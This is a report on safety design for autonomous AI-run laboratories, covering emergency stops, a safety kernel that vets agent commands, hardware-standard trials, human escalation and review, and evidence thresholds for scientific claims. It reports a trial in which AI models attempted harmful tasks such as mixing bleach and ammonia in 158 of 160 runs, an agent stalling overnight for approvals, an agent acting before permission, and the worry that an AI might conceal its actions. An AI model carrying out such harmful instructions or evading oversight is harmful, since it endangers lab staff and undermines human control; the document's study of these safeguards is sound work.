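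Some processes are too fast for a person or a language model to intervene. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for autonomous laboratories, cites flash Joule heating, which uses an electric current to heat a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

Guidance for ordinary robots already requires this separation. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* calls for an independent emergency stop on every robot system, and Grainger College of Engineering's *Robotics Safety* says that emergency stops must override all other functions. An agent may trigger a stop, since an extra trigger does no harm if the safe state is really safe, but it should not be able to block, delay or reset one. The stop also needs its own sensor, because if it shared a thermometer with the agent, a fault would give both the same wrong reading.

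The last layer of protection should work without software or electricity. *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture disks (thin plates that burst at a set pressure), which still function if the whole control system has failed.

### Safe-SDL's limits on what an agent can command

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026 by researchers at several Chinese institutions, notes that an agent can write a command that is valid code but still dangerous. It proposes a "safety kernel", a small, separate program that sits between the agent and the equipment and makes the final decision on every physical action.

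The kernel needs an operating envelope in mathematical form. The state of the laboratory, *x*, is a list of quantities such as temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks. Each limit is a function *c*(*x*) that must not exceed zero. For a vessel that must stay at or below 70 °C, *c*(*x*) is *T* − 70. Other functions can exclude a robot arm from part of the room, keep incompatible chemicals apart, or require one step before another.

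Checking the limit alone would often be too late, because a vessel at 69 °C may be heating too fast to stop at 70 °C. The framework therefore uses control barrier functions, which restrict how quickly the system may approach a limit. For the vessel, the margin is *h* = 70 − *T*, and a simple version of the rule is:

d*T*/d*t* ≤ γ(70 − *T*)

If γ is 0.1 per minute, the rule lets the vessel warm by up to 2 °C a minute at 50 °C, 0.5 °C a minute at 65 °C, and not at all at 70 °C. If the agent requests 3 °C a minute at 50 °C, the controller reduces the rate to 2 °C a minute, the smallest change that satisfies the rule. The controller runs on dedicated hardware close to the equipment.

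The guarantee holds only while some available action can satisfy the rule. If a reaction adds 5 °C a minute and full cooling removes 3 °C, the temperature rises whatever the controller does. The framework explicitly assumes enough control over the variables that matter. For an exothermic reaction, the envelope therefore has to limit the amount of unreacted reagent as well as the temperature.

The framework also borrows an idea from databases, where an operation such as a bank transfer either goes through completely or changes nothing. Under its CRUTD protocol, the system records the agent's request, reserves the equipment, simulates the whole operation and checks the simulated path against the limits. It acts only if the path passes, and it aborts if sensor readings stray too far from the prediction. It then confirms that the laboratory is in the intended state.

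In the team's main chemical example, an agent issues a command to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the kernel rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel accepts this.

All-or-nothing execution works well until the pump starts. After that, the comparison with a bank no longer holds, because nobody can remove half a dose of catalyst from a mixture. The protocol provides for "appropriate rollback" after a failure, but for many reactions the only option is to move to a safe state that someone has worked out in advance. The simulation is also less accurate for unfamiliar reactions, which autonomous laboratories often look for. The team recommends cautious assumptions about heat until experiments on a new reaction provide better data, which is sensible but would slow the campaigns that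 people build these laboratories for.

The mathematics of barrier functions is well established, and the team bases its design on working systems such as the laboratory software UniLabOS, but the complete framework is still a proposal. The evidence that agents need such a layer comes from other groups' tests, including LabSafety Bench, in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. The team calls the catalyst case a documented intervention, but it does not name the reaction or the reactor, or report how often the same check missed a danger or refused a safe command. The team defines measures for false alarms and response times, and a laboratory that published those figures would contribute more than another design would.

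### The Model Hardware Standard

A related idea is now in use on real equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS). The standard is a common format for drivers, the software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver accepts simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. It also produces a reference file for an agent, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply.

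*Holding the Light* (2026), by QuEra, a quantum computing company that took part, reports that MHS enforces the declared limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the AI model. This matches Du and colleagues' advice not to rely on the agent's instructions to enforce limits. But a driver is software, so it is no substitute for a hardware cut-out on a device that could injure someone.

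The limits themselves also need checking. Users describe each device in ordinary language, either on their own or by answering an agent's questions. If someone gives the wrong weight for a robot arm, the file may mislead the agent about what is safe. Before an agent uses the device, a person should compare the file with the manual and then try to exceed each limit under harmless conditions.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a critical blog essay, points out that a limit on equipment is not a limit on the experiment. The essay is mainly about spoiled samples and altered comparisons, but the example of the battery electrodes in the synchrotron furnace showed that the same gap exists in safety.

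QuEra published the most detailed trials. Its computers use lasers held at exact frequencies, and when a laser slips to the wrong frequency, the computer stops until someone corrects the laser. Anthropic's model Claude developed a recovery program by experimenting on a test laser. The team then disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, and the program restored the correct frequency in 695 of the 700 trials. It took between 0.9 and about 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. In the other five trials, it correctly reported the failure.

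The trials showed good recovery but did not test a safety stop. The program is a fixed script with no AI at run time, so the trials provide little evidence about how safe an agent would be in live control. QuEra's second experiment is closer to that case. Claude itself adjusted the laser's feedback settings, trying about 12,500 combinations, and the system detected and reversed every one that made the laser lose its lock. The last good setting in effect served as the safe state, which works for a laser because its settings are reversible.

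Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the safety of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on a setup with a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* lists the six faults they induced: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. MHS blocked all six before any hardware moved, a result also reported in Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*.

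Six faults is a very small sample. Even if they had been random samples of one kind of fault, blocking all six would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. MHS blocked every fault before anything moved, so the test shows it working as an interlock, but not whether it could stop a moving arm or leave a half-finished reaction in a safe state.

The pilots also suggest that an agent should not be left to improvise. At the drug company Genentech, Claude ran into an error caused by bubbles in a protein solution. It kept retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles, until researchers explained that the fault was physical and that it should move to a clean well. At QuEra, noze reports, Claude often stopped to wait for approval of slightly risky steps, so some experiments sat idle all night. The QuEra team preferred that to an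 agent that was not cautious enough. This was reasonable for a laser, but an exothermic reaction left without cooling would have needed intervention before morning.

All of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who have an interest in the standard's success. Two days after the launch, noze found no public specification, no tests that a driver must pass and no written security model. The partners deserve some credit for publishing their failures, and Anthropic says it will use the preview to develop further safety evaluations before it releases the standard openly.

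### Who may restart, and how often to test

Restarting can be more dangerous than stopping. If a stirrer stops while reagent is flowing in, the reagent may settle in a separate layer, and restarting the stirrer would then mix it all in at once. Someone has to determine the state of the process before any equipment moves again.

That is one reason emergency stops need a deliberate reset. On Standard Bots' Core robot arm, the button locks in place and a person has to twist it free before re-arming the robot, according to the maker's *Safety* page. An agent should not be able to reset the stop through software. It can help diagnose the fault, but its diagnosis may rest on the same mistake that caused the stop.

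The number of people who must agree to a restart should depend on the hazard. A trained operator can replace a missing plate and restart alone. After a vessel has overheated, the person responsible for the equipment should find the cause, and the safety office should agree that the repair fixes it. Whoever approved the campaign should decide separately whether it is still worth continuing.

*Safe-SDL* would automatically reduce an agent's autonomy after an incident and restore it only once people had found the root cause and verified the correction. An agent would typically need hundreds of operations without an incident to gain a higher level of autonomy. That is a modest standard for serious hazards, because 300 runs without an incident are consistent with an incident rate of about 1%. At that rate, a laboratory that ran 5,000 reactions a year would have 50 incidents.

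The stop needs regular tests because its faults usually stay hidden. If such faults arise at a rate λ and the laboratory tests the stop at intervals of τ, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λτ/2, because a fault can arise at any point between two tests. With one hidden fault expected every 100 years, yearly tests give 0.005, which only just meets the requirement for the ethanol vessel. Testing every six months gives 0.0025, while testing every two years gives 0.01, which lowers the stop to level 1.

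A useful test covers the whole chain. Someone warms the sensor and checks that the reagent valve closes and the cooling stays on. An agent can schedule these tests, but it should not be able to postpone them to finish a campaign. The laboratory should also count false alarms, because staff who lose a day's work to one every week will eventually find a way around the stop.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, it covers AI-based safety functions and machines with "self-evolving behaviour" for the first time. The control system of such a machine must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Releasing an emergency stop may allow a restart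 but must not cause one. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

The Next Web suggests that an MHS file limiting a robot arm's speed may be a regulated safety component. That is plausible, since the regulation treats some software as a safety component. But a fixed speed limit does not learn, so it probably would not need independent assessment as a self-evolving component. An AI model that decided when to stop the arm might need it, although it is less clear whether a model counts as self-evolving if it no longer learns once installed.

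The regulation exempts machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. It would therefore cover a plate handler on general sale but perhaps not a platform that a university built for one project. As an employer, the university would still have to follow a 2009 EU directive that requires work equipment to have a control that stops it completely and safely.

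## Points at which a person must decide

A safety stop works without anyone's judgement, but a person must decide at other points in a campaign, such as when an agent requests a reagent that nobody has assessed, or reports a result that could be either a discovery or an error caused by a blocked pipette.

Approval means that a person reads the plan before a run and accepts, changes or refuses it. Supervision means that a person watches the run and can intervene. Escalation means that the system must hand a decision to a named person when it meets a defined condition, called an escalation point.

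A person who approves a plan sees only what the planner expects to happen, while a supervisor sees what actually happens but has to stay alert through many hours when nothing goes wrong. Escalation takes much less of people's time, but it fails if the system doesn't detect the condition that should trigger it or if nobody answers. The laboratory therefore needs a deputy for nights and weekends, and a rule for what the equipment does while it waits for an answer. Silence should not count as approval, and if a process cannot wait safely, people have to decide before the run starts.

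### The usual triggers

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unassessed material | A reagent or sample that is not on the approved list | Dangerous mixtures of approved materials, or a wrongly labelled bottle |
| Breach of the operating envelope | A requested or measured value outside a limit | Hazards inside the limits, or a limit that someone entered wrongly |
| Irreversible step | A step that nobody can undo, such as using up the last of a patient's tissue | Harm that builds up over many small steps, or a step that nobody thought to list |
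| Low confidence | Cases where the software's own estimate is uncertain | Confident mistakes |
| Conflicting measurements | A faulty sensor, a failed transfer or a wrong interpretation | An error that affects both measurements alike |
| Surprising result | A departure from the prediction, whether an error or a discovery | Wrong results that look as expected |

Software can check a plan against a list of materials, limits or irreversible steps before an experiment starts. Conflicting measurements and surprising results appear only after it starts, so requiring a person to decide at those points often protects the reliability of the finding more than the safety of people in the laboratory.

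*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which conflicting measurements mattered. An agent analysed small reactions to find out which oxidant produced the most dye. In the wells with hypochlorite, nearly all the starting material had disappeared, which looks like success, but little dye had formed. A system that measured only the starting material would have favoured a poor oxidant and had no conflict to report.

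At Google, an agent noticed a surprising result and a person explained it. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), the agent diluted four dyes in steps that should each have halved the concentration. For three of the dyes, each step reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent reported the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. The operator watched a video of the plate from the side and saw that the pipette tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, so 68 to 70% of the dye went on to the next well instead of 50%. Some tips were also pressed against the bottom and partly blocked. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, which brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

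The agent could recognise this surprise because everyone knew the answer should be 2. In a search for new materials, the prediction comes from a model that may be poor. If the range of expected results is too narrow, the agent will ask questions constantly, and if it is too wide, errors will get through. The operator also needed the video, because the agent's summary contained only its guess. An escalation message should therefore include the raw evidence.

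Not every trigger needs a person's decision. In another of the Google trials, the agent resolved one faster than a person would have, and at least as well. It had tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, but the simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then used seven tips.

### When asking is worth the cost

A simple rule is to consult a person when:

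*pLc* > *k*

Here *p* is the probability of harm if the system goes ahead, *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, *c* is the chance that the person would catch the error, and *k* is the loss from asking.

Suppose an unusual movement has one chance in 1,000 of breaking a $50,000 detector, and an engineer who looked at the planned path would notice the problem half the time. Asking saves 0.001 × $50,000 × 0.5, or $25 on average. Five minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour costs $7.50, so the agent should ask. But at two in the morning, asking could leave an instrument idle for six hours. If an idle hour costs $100, asking costs more than $600. Under the same rule, the agent should not wake or wait for anyone, though it could do another measurement first and save the risky movement for the morning.

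If the same movement could seriously injure someone, and the laboratory counts such an injury as a $5 million loss, asking a person first saves $2,500 on average, so the instrument should wait for an answer.

This rule determines only whether to ask a person, not whether to run the experiment. If nobody can predict whether a new mixture will explode, *c* is close to zero and there is little point in asking, but the mixture may still explode. The laboratory should use a much smaller quantity behind a shield, or skip the experiment.

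The laboratory also has to decide who estimates *p*. If the agent does, it will give a low estimate when it is confidently wrong, which is when a person is most needed. It would be better for people to set a value for each type of action, based on past errors, and to let the agent raise that value but not lower it. For rare and severe accidents there may be no past errors to count, and then the rule only makes a guess explicit.

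### Reviewing 36,000 experiments

A person who spent five minutes reviewing each of the 36,000 recipes in the GPT-5 and Ginkgo project would need 3,000 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work. If the system referred only one recipe in a hundred to a person, the reviews would take 30 hours.

Reviewing whole plates at five minutes each would take about 48 hours for the project's 580 plates. With up to 78 recipes on a plate, the reviewer could have less than four seconds for each recipe. That may be long enough to see that a buffer is missing from every well, but not to think about one odd mixture.

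Whether escalation is good enough depends on what the triggers miss. Suppose 36 of the 36,000 recipes are dangerous, and the triggers flag 360 recipes, including 80% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer sees about 29 dangerous recipes among 331 harmless ones, and the other seven dangerous recipes never reach a person.

Under full review, somebody would see all 36 dangerous recipes, but people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard and his colleagues had volunteers search for a tool in cluttered images similar to airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If plan reviewers behaved the same way, full review would catch at most about 25 of the 36 recipes, while escalation would catch about 24 with a hundredth of the work.

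The 80% in this example is invented, and reading a recipe is not the same as searching an image. If the triggers flagged only 40% of the dangerous recipes, full review would be clearly better. The laboratory therefore has to measure what share of dangerous recipes its triggers flag. Randomly checking unflagged recipes would hardly help, because reviewing one in a hundred would take another 30 hours and find, on average, only 0.07 dangerous recipes out of the seven missed. A better test is to insert plans with known faults, without letting them reach the equipment, and count how many the triggers flag and how many of those the reviewer refuses. This also gives the laboratory an estimate of *c*.

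### How well people review

Reviewers tend to accept a machine's suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues measured it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who each graded 50 mammograms after seeing a grade they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped, but even the experts did much worse than if they had ignored the bad suggestions.

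An agent's plan is usually fluently written and can also influence the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer might do better to write down the main hazards of an experiment before seeing the agent's own assessment, though this takes longer.

Too many warnings also cause alarm fatigue. In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had faced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. In the example of the 36,000 recipes, 92% of the flags would be false alarms, which is in the same range. Asking a person a question therefore does some harm to their next answer. When the agent at the New York beamline asked permission to alter a sample's name, it used attention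 that its scientist might have needed later.

These experiments took place in hospitals, and no comparable trial with laboratory plans seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from AutoLabs, an AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's ordinary-language description of an experiment into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reports that the team tested 20 versions of the system, ten times each, on five experiments, from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis across several plates. The robot could carry out only two of the five experiments in full.

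Before AutoLabs sends a procedure to the robot, its language model reviews the draft against a checklist of points such as units, timing and transfers between plates. The model can repeat this review until it is confident that no errors remain. Reviews with the checklist improved the procedure. The model was better at finding wrong amounts when it worked without the checklist, but its revisions sometimes added water twice. Because the same kind of model writes and judges the plan, its confidence is a weak reason to skip review by a person.

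An expert systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs got much better results than the system did alone. But the engineer still overlooked some errors, including missing commands for the stirring speed, caps assigned to the wrong plate, and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. A missing stirring command could be dangerous in a reaction that gives off heat.

Users without that expertise made things worse. When they answered the system's clarifying questions, the results were less accurate than when AutoLabs used its own judgement. The rule for asking therefore needs another term, because a reviewer can also spoil a sound plan:

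*pLc* − (1 − *p*)*wD* > *k*

Here *w* is the chance that the person turns a sound plan into a faulty one, and *D* is the resulting loss. Suppose 10% of plans are faulty, a faulty plan wastes $1,000 of materials, and a novice catches 20% of the faults but spoils 5% of the sound plans. The first term is $20 and the second is $45, so asking the novice would lose money on average even if the answer were free. With an expert who catches 70% of the faults and spoils 1% of the sound plans, the terms are $70 and $9.

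These numbers are illustrative, and the PNNL team describes its results as a case study of one instrument. Still, the numbers are a reason to be wary of the common phrase "human in the loop", which doesn't specify what the human knows. An AutoLabs reviewer has to understand both the chemistry and the robot, and the team built the system because few people understand both.

### What language models know about laboratory hazards

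If people are slow and inconsistent reviewers, a laboratory might let a language model do the first review. LabSafety Bench tests whether models know enough to do this. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of realistic laboratory situations, with more than 3,000 open-ended questions about what could go wrong. None of the 19 models in the main published comparison scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a situation. The best commercial models did better on the multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is among the options.

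Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but a higher score may not mean safer work. *LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found that multiple-choice safety scores poorly predicted how safely the models handled laboratory tasks that require them to see and act. A laboratory should therefore not treat passing a written test as a reason to give an agent more freedom.

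An AI model's ability to recognise a hazard also doesn't ensure that it will refuse to create one. In September 2026 the company Robocurve asked AI models to perform dangerous tasks with a pair of robot arms, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. One task was to pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into the same cup, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. The others were to put a screwdriver in a toaster, a power bank in water and a can of compressed air on a burner, and to stab a doll. Excluding the doll task, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that month, attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials. They often failed to complete it, but because of clumsiness rather than caution.

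The trials tested whether the models obeyed a plain instruction, not whether they knew chemistry, and either model might well explain the danger of bleach and ammonia if asked. But in a laboratory where one agent plans and another operates the equipment, the operating agent receives plain instructions all day. A check outside the model should therefore enforce the list of chemicals that must never be mixed. A language model can still help by raising flags as an extra reviewer, because a false flag wastes only a few minutes. It should not be able to clear a flag that another check has raised.

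### One approval for each plan, or one for the campaign

Tobias and Wahab want responsible people to review and approve all experimental plans and the code that will run. The review would cover the hazards of the materials, how the system mixes and disposes of them, the biological strains and sequences, and the measures for spills and shutdown. Nobody should be able to alter a plan or its code after approval. A supervisor must also be available to pause or end the experiment, for example if the AI system tries to conceal what it is doing.

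They argue that AI is not yet trustworthy enough to be in charge of safety. They also argue that because no legal system holds a machine liable for damage, somebody has to stay closely connected to what the machine does, or an injured person may have nobody to sue. Finally, they expect that one serious accident would set back the whole field.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, ask for one approval per campaign. Before their agent could start, a researcher had to approve a form that fixed the objective, the wells the agent could measure, the instrument method, the volume of each injection into the instrument and the total number of injections. The researcher also had to switch on a separate permission for the agent to act, and could withdraw it at any time. With both in place, the agent chose which sample to measure next without asking.

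The case for this design is that choosing the next sample is a small, recurring decision that has little effect on the hazard. The researcher can save attention for exceptions, and the agent can work at night. In the trial, the agent once went 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

Software checked every request against the approved limits. Of the agent's 465 tool calls, the checks refused or postponed 12. One was an attempt to start an injection before the researcher had given permission. The other 11 were refused or postponed for administrative reasons, such as a repeated request, a full queue or an instrument that someone else was using. None concerned a chemical hazard, because the checks do not assess chemistry. People had prepared all 28 wells by hand, so the agent could waste a sample but not mix anything.

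The approved budget also changed the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues later replayed the campaign using stored measurements and different budgets. With a tight budget, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. In the one replay where it had enough injections for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. Whoever approves the budget is therefore also making a scientific choice and may not realise it.

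Approving every plan assumes that reviewers have the time, understand both the science and the code, and stay attentive after hundreds of harmless plans. Tobias and Wahab partly anticipate this problem by asking developers for visual symbols and short plain-language summaries. But a summary written by the agent may leave out the mistake that the reviewer needs to see. Approving a whole campaign assumes that one person can foresee at the start everything that matters, and that somebody will notice when permission should be withdrawn. Liu and colleagues did not test that second assumption. Nobody used the emergency stop during their campaign, and they have not yet run a campaign in which a set condition calls a person in.

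Given the evidence about reviewers, approval by campaign is better for work like this, where no choice within the limits could hurt anyone. A person who had to approve each injection would soon click without reading. The legal argument is not an objection either, because a named researcher still signed for the campaign.

Approving the limits once for the whole campaign would be a weaker choice if the agent also prepared the reactions, which Liu and colleagues plan as their next step. Their form limits wells and injections, but not temperatures or combinations of reagents. They suggest adding a separate agent to assess chemical hazards before a person approves the limits. Given how models have done on hazard tests, a chemist should check that assessment. If even the most hazardous mixture within the limits would be tolerable, one approval could still cover the campaign. If not, a person should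 approve each plan that includes a dangerous step, and these plans should be few enough to read properly.

Tobias and Wahab's ban on changes after approval is worth keeping in both cases, as the Toronto campaign shows. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without a second approval. This caused no harm, and the campaign ended up using exactly 20 injections. But the list of wells or the method could presumably have been changed in the same way, and a laboratory should prevent such unapproved changes before relying on a single approval for anything more dangerous than finished samples.

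## The significance of a claim and the evidence it calls for

A campaign can stay within every approved limit and injure nobody but still produce a false claim. The amount of evidence a laboratory should have before announcing a result depends on how significant the result is, much as the depth of a hazard analysis depends on the hazards.

### Four things people mean by "significant"

People who call a result significant may have any of four properties in mind, and a result can have one without the others:

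- Statistical significance: how rarely chance alone would produce data at least as extreme if there were no real effect. That probability is the p-value. Physicists at Fermilab eventually showed beyond reasonable doubt that top quarks can appear singly as well as in pairs. But theory had predicted it, and hardly anyone had believed otherwise, as Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, points out.
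- Novelty: whether anyone has found the result before. The cheapest recipe from the GPT-5 and Ginkgo project was new, but it was no great surprise that some untried recipe would beat the old benchmark.
- Prior improbability: how unlikely the claim was before the new evidence. A fresh report of cold fusion would be highly improbable but not novel, since two chemists announced the same thing in 1989.
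- Consequences: what happens if people act on the claim, especially if it is wrong. A test that finds donated blood free of HIV is routine and gives the expected answer, but a mistake could infect a patient.

A claim's significance depends on how improbable it is and on its consequences. If accepted, an improbable claim would change beliefs the most, and a consequential one would change what people do. Statistical significance describes the evidence, not the claim. Novelty mostly affects who gets the credit, though it also means that nobody else has checked the result yet.

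### Why improbable claims need more evidence

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the odds on a claim:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a laboratory wants odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a claim before announcing it. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 4 needs a likelihood ratio of 40, because 40 × 1/4 = 10. A claim that starts at 1 to 999 needs a ratio of 9,990.

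If a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16, which is too low for either claim. At the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be at most 2% for the first claim and 0.008% for the second.

The target of 10 to 1 should itself depend on the consequences. If acting on a true claim gains *G* and acting on a false one loses *L*, acting pays on average once the odds exceed *L*/*G*. The evidence required is therefore:

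likelihood ratio = (*L*/*G*) × (odds against the claim at the start)

A laboratory that wrongly adopts a new washing solution for DNA synthesis might lose about as much as it would gain from a good one. If the odds that the solution is good start at 1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough, meaning the evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If a wrong drug dose would do 100 times as much harm as the right dose would do good, a claim with the same starting odds needs a ratio of 400.

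Few scientists do this calculation explicitly. Cousins writes that particle physicists informally weigh their prior belief and the consequences of each kind of error, and he thinks the harm from announcing a false discovery to the world's press helped to justify the high threshold for the Higgs boson.

Equipment faults, as well as chance, can make a false claim look well supported. If the claim were false and a fault had a 1% probability of producing the same result, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 100, however small the p-value. A claim that started at odds of 1 to 999 could then reach only about 1 to 10. In 2011, neutrinos sent from CERN to a detector in Italy seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result was six standard deviations from what relativity predicts. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable, so measuring more neutrinos would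 have lowered the p-value without correcting the error.

In physics, a result of three standard deviations (3σ) corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 740, and 5σ to about 1 in 3.5 million. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that, once a search has allowed for the number of places it looked, chance stops being the main worry near 3σ. Beyond that, the question is whether an uncontrolled error produced the signal. A laboratory with an improbable claim should therefore look for errors next, not repeat the same run. Google's partly blocked pipette tips, for example, would have given the wrong dilution however many times the run was repeated.

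### False positives at machine scale

A laboratory that tested 36,000 hypotheses, one for each recipe in the Ginkgo project, at a significance threshold of 0.001 would get about 36 positive results even if every hypothesis were false. If 36 of the hypotheses were true and the test detected 80% of those, about 29 of the 65 positives would be real effects, but the laboratory would not know which ones.

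Particle physicists faced the problem of chance findings in the 1960s, when they looked for new particles as bumps in graphs. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reports Arthur Rosenfeld's 1968 estimate that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce about three bumps of 4σ every year, but one of 5σ only every 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ, and 5σ became the convention for a discovery. He also warned that a weak bump could grow during analysis, and that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". A colleague's program tested this by hiding a real graph among a hundred simulated ones. The first experimenter to try it picked two simulations as significant and dismissed his own data.

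The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Across 36,000 tests, keeping the chance of even one false positive below 5% requires a p-value below 0.0000014 for each test. This stricter threshold causes the laboratory to miss more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false leads among the results it selects. Grosso and colleagues compared the two on simulated searches of 50 datasets, 10 of which contained a real signal. Bonferroni found 3.4 of the 10 signals on average and produced at least one false lead in 4% of searches. Benjamini–Hochberg found 4.9 on average but produced at least one false lead in 22% of searches.

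They recommend the looser method for screening, followed by a strict test on fresh data. An autonomous laboratory could repeat all 65 positives from the example with less than 0.2% of the work of the original campaign. At the same threshold of 0.001, it would keep about 23 of the 29 real effects and, on average, 0.04 false positives. This assumes that chance produced the false positives, since a faulty instrument would probably repeat its mistake.

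Random error also inflates the top result in a campaign that tests no hypotheses and only looks for the best recipe. If 36,000 recipes were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 5%, the best would look about 20% better than average. Measuring the winner again removes this bias, which is one reason to trust Ginkgo's separate test in small tubes more than a top score on a plate.

Counting the tests is harder than correcting for them. An agent that tries ten ways of analysing each dataset may have run 360,000 tests rather than 36,000. An agent that checks its data ten times as they accumulate, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, will report an effect about 19% of the time when none exists. Grosso and colleagues discuss e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the analyst stops, though p-values have more power when the analysis plan is fixed in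 advance.

The set of analyses to correct for also has no natural limit. A student might correct for one analysis, while the head of the laboratory might correct for every analysis the laboratory has ever run. Grosso and colleagues ask only that each paper state which set it used. An autonomous laboratory should be able to do so, because its software can log the failed tests that a human scientist might forget.

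### Lyons's table of discovery thresholds

In 2013 the physicist Louis Lyons proposed replacing the single 5σ rule with a graded one. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, rated 14 kinds of search by how surprising a discovery would be, how much impact it would have, how many places the search covered, and how far it was exposed to systematic errors (those that do not average out with more data). These are six of them:

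| Search | Surprise | Impact | Places to look | Systematic errors | Suggested σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single top quarks | None | Low | One | No | 3 |
| Neutrino oscillations | Medium | High | Two unknown quantities | No | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Unknown mass | Medium | 5 |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very high | Very many | Yes | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | None | High | Enormous number | Yes | 7 |
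| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | One | Yes | Over 8 |

The first two columns of ratings are close to improbability and consequences, and the other two describe how easily the evidence could mislead. Lyons did not derive the numbers from a formula, and said he meant them to provoke discussion. The last row shows the limits of a threshold, because a loose cable can produce 8σ as easily as 6σ. Lyons argues that it is better to deal with uncertain systematic errors directly than to raise the threshold for every experiment. If systematic errors dominate a result and the team has underestimated them by a factor of two, a reported 5σ is really 2.5σ, and the p-value is about 20,000 times larger than it seemed.

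The table provoked discussion, but physicists did not adopt it. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) repeated the case against a uniform 5σ three years later. When the LIGO observatory announced gravitational waves in 2016, it claimed only a significance above 5.1σ, and physicists accepted the discovery without asking for 7σ. The discovery was easier to accept because two detectors had recorded the same signal and its shape matched the theory.

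In November 2026 Lyons, with Grosso and a third co-author, proposed another scheme with fewer grades. It sets thresholds of 5σ for new physics, 3.5σ for confirming something that established theory predicts, and 3σ for flagging an anomaly that others should follow up. All three apply after correction for the places searched within the analysis. In the ATLAS experiment's evidence for the Higgs boson, this correction reduced the significance from 5.9σ at one mass to 5.1σ over the whole range of masses. Like the earlier scheme, this one is a proposal for discussion. Three grades seem more likely to be adopted than 14 separate judgements, and a laboratory could apply them without arguing about each case.

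### The life detection scale

Astrobiologists have a long record of exciting claims that did not last. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) quotes an astronomer who said in 2010 that the chances of life on a newly reported planet were "100 percent". Later analyses cast doubt on whether the planet existed. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and his colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale in *Nature*. A claim climbs seven levels:

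1. Someone detects a signal that life is known to produce.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. They show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there.
5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. Further observations rule out the alternative explanations that others have proposed since the announcement.
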